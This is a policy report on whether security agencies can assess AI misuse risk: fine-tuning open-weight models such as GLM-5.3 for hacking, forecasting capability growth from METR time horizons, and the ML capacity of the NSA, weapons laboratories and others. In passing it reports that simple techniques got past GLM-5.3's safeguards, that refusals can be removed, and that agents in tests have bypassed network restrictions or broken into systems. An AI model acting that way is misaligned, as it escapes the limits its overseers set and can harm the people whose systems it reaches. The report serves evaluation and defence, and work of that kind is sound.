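There are good reasons not to treat this result as a ceiling. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and lacked, among other things, examples of previously undiscovered flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds and did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since training the model half-heartedly would have made it look safer to release.

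Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open-weight models the same training as gpt-oss, so their comparison probably understates what those models could do and overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was. But they warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases could each add very little and together reach a dangerous level.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

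Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has provided the clearest recent evidence that further training can greatly improve a model's hacking ability. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that both models use the same 700-billion-parameter base. The improvement therefore probably came from later training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the newer model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

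Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

A criminal group might not have been able to do the same, because Z.ai built the model and has its own training team and computers. But OpenAI's disappointing hacking result from a year earlier does not show that cyber training adds little in general. A hostile state with resources like Z.ai's is a realistic attacker to consider.

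CAISI, the American testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2 in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February but well behind the strongest closed American models. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup was working.

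CAISI did not further train GLM-5.2. It says it tested no version with the built-in safeguards removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound. Removing refusals might have made little difference for hacking, because the model never refused in ten exploit-development tasks. Further training in hacking evidently could have made a difference, as Z.ai showed a few weeks later.

The biology results are less conclusive because CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The published assessment therefore gives little idea of how much a fine-tuned GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon, though CAISI may have done further work that it did not publish.

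CAISI's other public evaluations of Chinese models follow a similar pattern. In April it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The write-up does not describe any fine-tuning, and neither does *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. The two institutes published that assessment on 23 July, a few days before the planned release of the weights, so they may have had no chance to train the model.

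CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It is unclear whether CAISI fine-tuned it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, so an attacker would hardly need fine-tuning to overcome refusals. It would be more useful for an assessor to estimate how much someone else could improve the model's hacking ability with further training.

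These evaluations show that CAISI can run large open-weight models properly and compare them carefully, but not whether it can carry out a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

### What a worst-case test takes

Few organisations have everything that such a test needs.

| What the test needs | What it is for | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or deep access | Changing the model | Anyone, once the weights are public; otherwise only the developer |
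| Computing power | Training runs and repeated testing | AI companies, and governments willing to pay |
| Training data | Teaching the skills an attacker would want | AI companies for general skills; domain specialists for sensitive ones |
| Experienced trainers | Choosing methods and finding out why a run failed | Mainly AI companies, with some in universities and testing institutes |
| Domain experts | Writing tasks, grading answers and judging what an improvement means | Weapons laboratories, security agencies and specialist groups such as SecureBio |

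AI companies come closest, but even OpenAI needed outside help. It worked with SecureBio on the external tests and used questions developed with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. For a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, biologists with doctorates wrote up procedures they had used, and 12 others answered 52 questions to provide a human baseline. This help did not give OpenAI the secret knowledge that weapons laboratories have about where real programmes fail.

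A weapons laboratory has that knowledge, but it would need people who can run the training and recognise when it has gone wrong. A model trained on classified material might reproduce it, so the laboratory would have to train the model on secure computers and guard the resulting weights. Even without classified data, a successful test produces a more dangerous model than the original. OpenAI did not release its trained versions.

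An agency that can't afford the largest training runs can still do some testing. OpenAI's budget in the millions represents a rich and capable attacker. Removing a model's refusals costs much less, and someone else has already done it for many popular models. Training on a small number of expert demonstrations is also fairly cheap. An agency could start with these tests and keep the expensive runs for models that come close to a worrying threshold, though the cheap tests would still miss a gain like GLM-5.3's.

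A new team would also have no standard procedure to follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that assessing an open-weight model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, but says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Two competent teams could train the same model, reach different scores and have no agreed way to decide which score was closer to the worst case.

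### Open-weight models in the US testing scheme

The US government's voluntary testing scheme gives its agencies little reason to learn how to judge what further training could add to a model. Agencies get up to 30 days to examine a qualifying model before its general release, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. On 4 August 2026, White House officials told AI companies that the scheme would not cover open-weight models. The unpublished framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source, according to the people who described it in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the scheme to open-weight models.

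Nextgov notes that the timing was awkward because, on the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice.

The government can still test open-weight models despite the exclusion, because anyone can download them. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report about three weeks after the model's release. But other people had copies by then, so testing before release is worth more for open-weight models than for closed ones. A voluntary American scheme would probably not have attracted many Chinese developers, but it could have given the government early access to American open-weight models and help from the people who trained them.

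The exclusion also affects what the testers learn. With a closed model, they can practise elicitation, often with some safeguards turned off. They have less reason to train it, because most attackers could do so only through a fine-tuning service or by stealing the weights. Staff who work only on the models in the scheme may become very good at prompts and scaffolds without running a worst-case training test. They could practise such tests now, without a change to the scheme, on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose weights are public.

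## Forecasting how fast models improve

A misuse finding describes one model, but the decisions based on it take months to carry out. Developers have to build and test safeguards, evaluators have to write new tasks and time people doing them, and agencies have to find staff, which can take even longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that even with a finished set of tasks, one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks during the runs and people have to check for cheating. The agencies' advice therefore has to account for the models that will exist when it takes effect.

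The US government had trouble forecasting how fast models would improve in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better at hacking than earlier models. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hastily set up a taskforce, and the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. A general warning does little good unless officials know roughly when they need to be ready.

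### Benchmark scores and training compute

The simplest way to forecast progress is to plot the best score on a benchmark against the date and extend the line. This works while models still get a fair share of the tasks wrong. Once they approach the highest achievable score, the benchmark is saturated, and even a big improvement in the models hardly changes the result. That maximum may be well below 100%, since errors in the benchmark can make some tasks impossible.

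Scores are also a poor measure of how much better one model is than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scores can rank models, but that a small rise might reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. In a simulated network attack, a model's first complete success may matter far more to a defender than a later rise from 60% to 65%.

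Forecasters can instead start from the computing power used in training. As developers use more of it, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve. A company can measure the curve on small models and estimate how a much larger one will do before paying to train it. But nobody has a reliable way to turn a lower prediction error into a probability that the model can write a working exploit. Outsiders also often have to guess how much computing power a company used. The method misses gains from later training, such as GLM-5.3's improvement in hacking.

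### Time horizons and doubling times

A time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time, so unlike a score out of 100, it has no fixed ceiling. For most of its tasks, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. The model gets six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

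METR put GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. That success rate is an average, and the model's chance at a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

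If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it follows this formula:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon today, t is the number of months ahead, and d is the doubling time in months. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling time of about 7 months. The newer figure, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is about 3.6 months. Over 12 months, the two give very different results:

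- With d = 7, the horizon grows by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times.
- With d = 3.6, it grows by 2^(12/3.6), or about 10 times.

An agency that still used the older trend would underestimate models' horizons by a factor of three within a year and more than nine within two. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. A year from now, the longest horizon would be about 89 hours on the older trend and 272 on the newer one.

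The time until models reach a given level is t = d × log2(H/H0), where d is the doubling time, H is the target task length and H0 is the starting task length. For example, an agency might be worried about tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or roughly a month of work. Starting from 27 hours, models would get there in about 18 months on the older trend and 9 months on the newer one. An agency that needed a year to prepare would be ready six months early on the older trend but three months late on the newer one.

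Estimated doubling times for AI hacking capabilities have also shortened. UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, then did significantly better than the faster trend predicted. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that applied METR's method to hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

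| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| UK AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| METR, March 2025 | Mostly software | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

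These estimates are not strictly comparable. UK AISI's February figure, for example, is for 80% reliability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and that limit reduces the best models' performance on long tasks.

The pace could also change again. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

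### How much depends on the tasks

The estimated doubling time can change even when the models do not. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, corrected or removed faulty ones, and retested 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because of the new tasks. This raised the implied growth rate from about 4.6 times a year to about 6.9 times. The time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

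An agency can trust METR's estimate of the growth rate more than a claim that a model has reached a time horizon of, say, 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

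Models may not be improving steadily even if their time horizons double at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long tasks take people with how hard the same tasks are for AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in earlier years may have come from models moving through this easier range.

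METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks, since it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, its horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that range spans about 13 months of progress. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

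Replacing outdated tests is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. The IFP budget for CAISI assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, but METR's experience suggests that this is far too optimistic, at least for tests of general software and hacking ability.

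### From software to weapons

Neither H0 nor d carries over directly from software to weapons work. METR expects horizons in different fields to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do a day's programming might manage only minutes of some other job. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends, from different starting points, in fields such as self-driving and computer use. These trends are a good reason to expect abilities relevant to weapons to grow as well, but they do not give a doubling time for those abilities.

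The recent speed-up may be partly specific to software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically, whereas laboratory advice has no such quick check.

Human working time is also an awkward measure for laboratory work. A culture may need a week to grow, during which the scientist does very little. A month-long procedure may involve only a few hours of difficult decisions, and a model might help with those long before it reached a one-month horizon on software tasks. Even a model with a very long horizon cannot supply manual skill or materials. An assessor would do better to forecast progress on each difficult step separately, using tests of that step, and ask the weapons specialists which of the remaining barriers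 a better model could remove.

Unlike most real work, METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use models. For 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google.

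An attacker's work may or may not be quick to check. Writing an exploit for a known flaw is close to METR's tasks, because testing the program shows whether it works. Running a secret weapons project involves many decisions that can't be checked quickly. METR added some tasks of that kind in November, and Faisal reports that METR found none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use. There are too few hard-to-check tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them.

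### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have led to an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 was released that month with a horizon of a little over two hours, or about three and a half hours on METR's later set of tasks.

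In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she abandoned that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the figure does not show which forecast was better. Anyone who wants to score a forecast like this needs to say in advance how they will handle a change in the test.

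Panels of experts or practised forecasters can consider evidence that a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method or a planned data centre, but they depend heavily on what their members know about models. For a report published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records when AI would match a team of top virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test. Most did not expect it before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. This is one of the few forecasts of a dangerous capability that can be checked against a result, and neither knowledge of biology nor general forecasting skill was enough to get it right.

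Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Mythos Preview with the earlier trend in models' hacking ability, using an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well models develop exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, but it was available to selected organisations in April.

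Many people missed the jump at first. Some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, which hid the difference. Epoch AI also had to work out the highest possible score on a benchmark that asked models to exploit 898 flaws in real software. The benchmark's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws could be exploited in the required way, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. An analyst who took the published percentages at face value would have overestimated the room for improvement.

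The evidence on finding new flaws was much less clear, because no unsaturated benchmark measured that skill. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A single forecast of "hacking ability" would have hidden the difference between the two skills.

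People also disagree about whether Mythos broke the trend. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that its abilities were in line with expectations given the model's size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break. If so, someone who knew Anthropic's training plans could have made a better forecast than someone with only the benchmark scores. UK AISI says it is unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI fitted its trend after the event, so its review measures how surprising the model was, not how accurate any earlier forecast was.

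### What intelligence analysts bring

Intelligence agencies have been forecasting from incomplete evidence for much longer than AI evaluators have. American analysts use a common scale for uncertainty, on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. Some agencies have let outsiders check their work. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of about 80% happened about 80% of the time. When the analysts erred, they were usually too cautious.

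Agencies have also long tracked foreign weapons programmes, with a mixed record. In July 1949, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The analysts knew a great deal about how to make a bomb, since the United States had made several, but they misjudged how fast another country could do it.

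Much of this experience should be useful for AI. Analysts who are used to giving ranges will be less tempted to report a single date, and they know how to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives. Agencies can also collect information that nobody else has about a foreign developer's chips, electricity supply, recruitment and plans, which forecasts based on training compute usually lack. For a Chinese model, a good estimate of the next training run might improve a forecast more than another year of benchmark scores.

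To forecast how fast models improve, intelligence agencies need people who know which information matters. A nuclear programme needs large plants that take years to build, whereas Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Satellite photographs of a data centre would not show that a company had started training its model on hacking tasks. IFP suggests that a better-funded CAISI could help the agencies decide what to collect on foreign AI projects, which would bring machine learning expertise into that decision.

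Good calibration cannot make up for starting from the wrong trend. An analyst who assumes a seven-month doubling time may state the uncertainty carefully and still give a central estimate for a year ahead that is three times too low. To choose a better trend, the analyst has to know when a benchmark is saturated, when testers have changed the token budget, or when a new training method works mainly on tasks whose answers computers can check. This requires machine learning expertise, which general forecasting practice does not provide.

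Agencies could find out fairly quickly how well their skills transfer to AI forecasting, because AI forecasts can be checked within months. An analyst might estimate the probability that a public model will complete a particular simulated attack by June. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy on which lower is better, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If a model completes the attack, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. An agency could ask its intelligence analysts, machine learning researchers and mixed teams the same questions, and compare their scores after a year.

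## Machine learning capacity in security agencies and weapons laboratories

Most of what outsiders know about AI testing in the security agencies comes from presidential orders, officials' speeches and news reports. The agencies publish few test results of their own, so outsiders can seldom examine their methods or compare their scores. An order to build a testing team shows only that a president wanted one, and a contract for a model shows that an agency can use it, but neither proves that anyone there can draw out a model's abilities, train it further or forecast what the next model will be able to do.

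### Who had to test what

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, October 2024), known as NSM-25, is the most detailed public plan for dividing AI testing among US agencies. It put the US AI Safety Institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, while agencies with secret knowledge were to run classified tests. The NSA, working through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop rapid, systematic tests of how far AI could speed up offensive cyber operations.

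The Energy Department, acting mainly through the NNSA, was responsible for nuclear risks. It was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, keep a set of automated tests up to date, and give specialists a way to probe models by hand. It had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days, and within 30 days of receiving the model. The tests had to cover the model largely as released and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that could improve its performance. This requirement shows that the drafters understood that testing only the released model could mislead. The department also had to report every year on whether its methods were adequate.

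Plans for classified chemical and biological tests were less advanced. The Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to write a roadmap, which had to include ways to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. The NSA's 120-day deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. It is unclear which deadlines the agencies met.

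President Trump changed the arrangement in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber abilities. The NSA's director sets the threshold at which a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. NIST, the parent body of the civilian testing centre, has only a consulting role. Companies that take part give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation when the tasks are already finished, so a team could do careful elicitation in 30 days if it were prepared, but probably not if it still had to build its tools.

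Three days later, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This cancelled the instruction to test fine-tuned models for nuclear risks, and the public text of the two new documents does not replace it.

| Risk | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AI Safety Institute leads unclassified tests; NSA builds classified ones | NSA, Treasury and CISA build a classified benchmark; NSA's director decides which models qualify |
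| Nuclear | Energy Department, with tests of fine-tuned models where appropriate | No assignment in the public texts |
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute leads unclassified tests; Energy and Homeland Security help plan classified ones | No assignment in the public texts |

The work may be continuing despite the blanks. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days, and that annex could cover these weapons. Agencies were also free to keep any teams they had already built, and CAISI still leads unclassified biological and chemical evaluations.

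NSPM-11 calls for testing, but mostly of the AI that the security agencies rely on. The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods. Judging by the rest of the memorandum, these methods are mainly meant to establish whether a system is reliable and secure, rather than what an attacker could do with it. Two other provisions could help more with misuse assessment. The AI Security Center may run joint exercises with AI companies in which testers attack a model, and the government plans an AI test range if Congress funds it.

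### The NSA

The NSA's specialist team for this work is the AI Security Center, which it had renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center by October 2026. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, reports in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the team works with CAISI on evaluations. The team also advises a group studying how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. This suggests that the team does practical testing, though its size is secret.

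The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency had used AI in various forms for decades and now wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a company's ordinary service, run a copy of a model on government computers, or receive a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. It is also unclear how much the agency's decades of experience help with eliciting the capabilities of large language models, which did not exist for most of that time.

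The NSA's experiments with Anthropic's Mythos are better evidence. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the agency has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and has evaluated how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Getting the most out of Mythos would take the same elicitation work as a misuse assessment. The staff could also observe how much a frontier model helps experienced state hackers against real targets, which civilian testers cannot. But they might only have connected the model to their existing tools and found it useful.

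These experiments depend on companies and on other parts of the government. Some NSA staff temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Testers who lose access to a model for several weeks also lose practice with it, and at the current pace of releases, a newer one may be out by the time they return.

Other public evidence shows the NSA as a user of AI. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency hopes AI will speed up analysis that now takes days or weeks.

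In October 2026, the NSA (2026) joined CAISSI, CISA and other agencies in publishing ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices cover cases where an agent bypasses network restrictions, moves sensitive data or breaks into a system it was not supposed to access. Giving useful advice on these problems requires some familiarity with running agents in tests, but because several agencies wrote the guidance, outsiders cannot tell how much of that familiarity came from the NSA.

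The NSA is also reorganising, replacing its directorates with five centres, one of them for AI, which should be fully working by January (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*). In September, it was still unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the NSA's AI security team. Paul Nakasone, a former director, thinks the overhaul is probably necessary, but he warned that its success depends on how well the NSA carries it out and on a workforce under growing retirement pressure (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*).

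A separate AI centre could bring scattered specialists together, but it could also move testers to other work, because the main aim of the reorganisation is to get intelligence to the battlefield faster.

The NSA probably has to supply most of the technical skill for the new cyber benchmark. Horizon describes the Treasury as relatively new to AI work, with little public information about its capacity. CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year and was on its third acting director.

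### The weapons and supercomputing laboratories

The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Livermore also has one of the Energy Department's largest supercomputers, as do Oak Ridge and Argonne, which are outside the weapons complex. Horizon reports that the department's machines were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

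Hosting a model removes some practical obstacles to testing it. Scientists can include secret design information in their prompts, which they could not send to an ordinary commercial service, and they can give the model a large token budget if the computer has spare capacity. They can also fine-tune the model if the agreement with its developer allows it. But a laboratory can install a model for its physicists to use without anyone measuring how much it could help a foreign weapons programme.

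Some evidence suggests that the laboratories do more than use models. In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a joint study measuring uplift, meaning how far GPT-4o could help both novices and trained scientists with standard biology tasks in a physical laboratory. The NNSA has also worked with Anthropic on a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear topics. The best documentary evidence that the laboratories have tried further training for misuse tests is the 2024 order to test fine-tuned models. However, the order does not show that they did so, and Biden told the Energy Department only to "seek to develop" the capability.

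Oak Ridge has shown some of the engineering skill that such training needs. In 2023, its researchers reported training a trillion-parameter language model on about 3,000 of the processors in Frontier, the laboratory's supercomputer. They wanted to find efficient ways to spread the work across the machine, so they did not train the model to completion. Anyone who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, faces similar problems. But an experiment on speed gives little practice in choosing training data or working out why a run has failed to improve the model.

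The laboratories would still be a natural place for classified tests, especially if these expanded beyond hacking. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in mid-2025 that work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI could be based in the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The laboratories have a large scientific workforce and, according to Horizon, some experience of evaluation. But NSPM-11 instructs the Energy Department to apply AI to national security through its Genesis Mission, and laboratory AI specialists who build tools for that programme have less time to test models for misuse.

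### DARPA, IARPA and the Pentagon's AI office

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, mainly fund outside research. IARPA's TrojAI programme funded work on finding hidden triggers that attackers plant in models. DARPA's SABER programme aims to assess the security of battlefield systems that use AI. Both programmes concern attacks on AI systems more than the use of AI to carry out attacks, but researchers who have learned to break a model in one way often have a good idea of how to test it in other ways.

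DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is closer to misuse assessment. Outside teams competed to build systems around language models that could find and repair software flaws without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws in the August 2025 final, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. Both the models and the teams' scaffolds had improved during that year. DARPA therefore knows how to get good elicitation work from outsiders. But most of those outsiders returned to their companies and universities, so the NSA could not simply call on them the next time a model needed testing.

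The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI and works to get tools to the armed forces. In 2025, it lost several senior leaders and technical staff and moved down the department's hierarchy. Little public evidence suggests that it elicits dangerous capabilities from frontier models. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is even further from this work, since its best-known AI work automates the analysis of satellite images.

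### GCHQ and Dstl

Britain's main tester of frontier models is UK AISI, a civilian body, and the country's security agencies contribute to that work. GCHQ is the signals intelligence agency and includes the National Cyber Security Centre. Dstl is the defence ministry's research laboratory, and its scientists at Porton Down have long experience with chemical and biological weapons. In February 2025, the government announced that UK AISI would work with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI. GCHQ and Dstl also belong to the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in 2024 as a partnership with universities and companies.

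The National Cyber Security Centre is one of the few security agencies that have published forecasts about AI. In May 2025, it judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. On the scale British analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%.

Kimi K3's success in a simulated network attack in July 2026 does not refute the forecast, because a practice network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one. But it shows that the forecast is hard to score, since people can reasonably disagree about what counts as "advanced". The centre's analysts are willing to make public forecasts, but a forecast tied to a named test would make their skill easier to judge.

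It is much harder to tell whether GCHQ or Dstl could elicit a frontier model's capabilities or fine-tune it without UK AISI's help. Dstl's role in the partnership suggests that it mainly contributes knowledge of weapons, but this is a guess based on how the government describes the two bodies.

The table sorts the evidence by skill. "Unclear" means that public evidence does not show whether a body has the skill, and a body marked that way may be very good at it.

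| Body | Uses frontier models | Draws out dangerous abilities | Trains models further | Forecasts progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Yes, including Mythos | Probably, in cyber | Unclear | Unclear |
| Weapons laboratories | Yes, including on classified computers | Probably, for nuclear risks | Had orders to try in 2024; outcome unclear | Unclear |
| Oak Ridge | Unclear | Unclear | Large-scale training experiments | Unclear |
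| DARPA and IARPA | Through the teams they fund | Through the teams they fund | Through the teams they fund | Unclear |
| Pentagon's AI office | Yes; adoption is its main job | Little public sign | Unclear | Unclear |
| GCHQ | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, through the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Dstl | Unclear | As a partner of UK AISI | Unclear | Unclear |

### Reasons to think the agencies have the skill

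The argument for the agencies is most convincing for the NSA and hacking. The NSA has long been one of the largest employers of mathematicians in the United States, and Horizon credits it with one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent. A good mathematician or programmer can learn to run language models fairly quickly. An experienced hacker reading a cyber agent's transcript can also see that the agent found a way in and then wasted its budget elsewhere, which a machine learning researcher might miss.

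Elicitation in cyber tests also gives quick feedback. An operator who changes the scaffold can see within hours whether the model breaks into more machines, and then try again. An agency that uses models against real networks every day could become good at elicitation through that work, even if it doesn't consider the work evaluation.

This argument is weaker for biology and for further training. NSA hackers can't check a laboratory protocol, and weapons scientists who can check one may have no experience with reinforcement learning. General mathematical ability is also not enough to know which training settings work for a particular model. People mostly learn that by training models, and the companies have done far more of this than the agencies.

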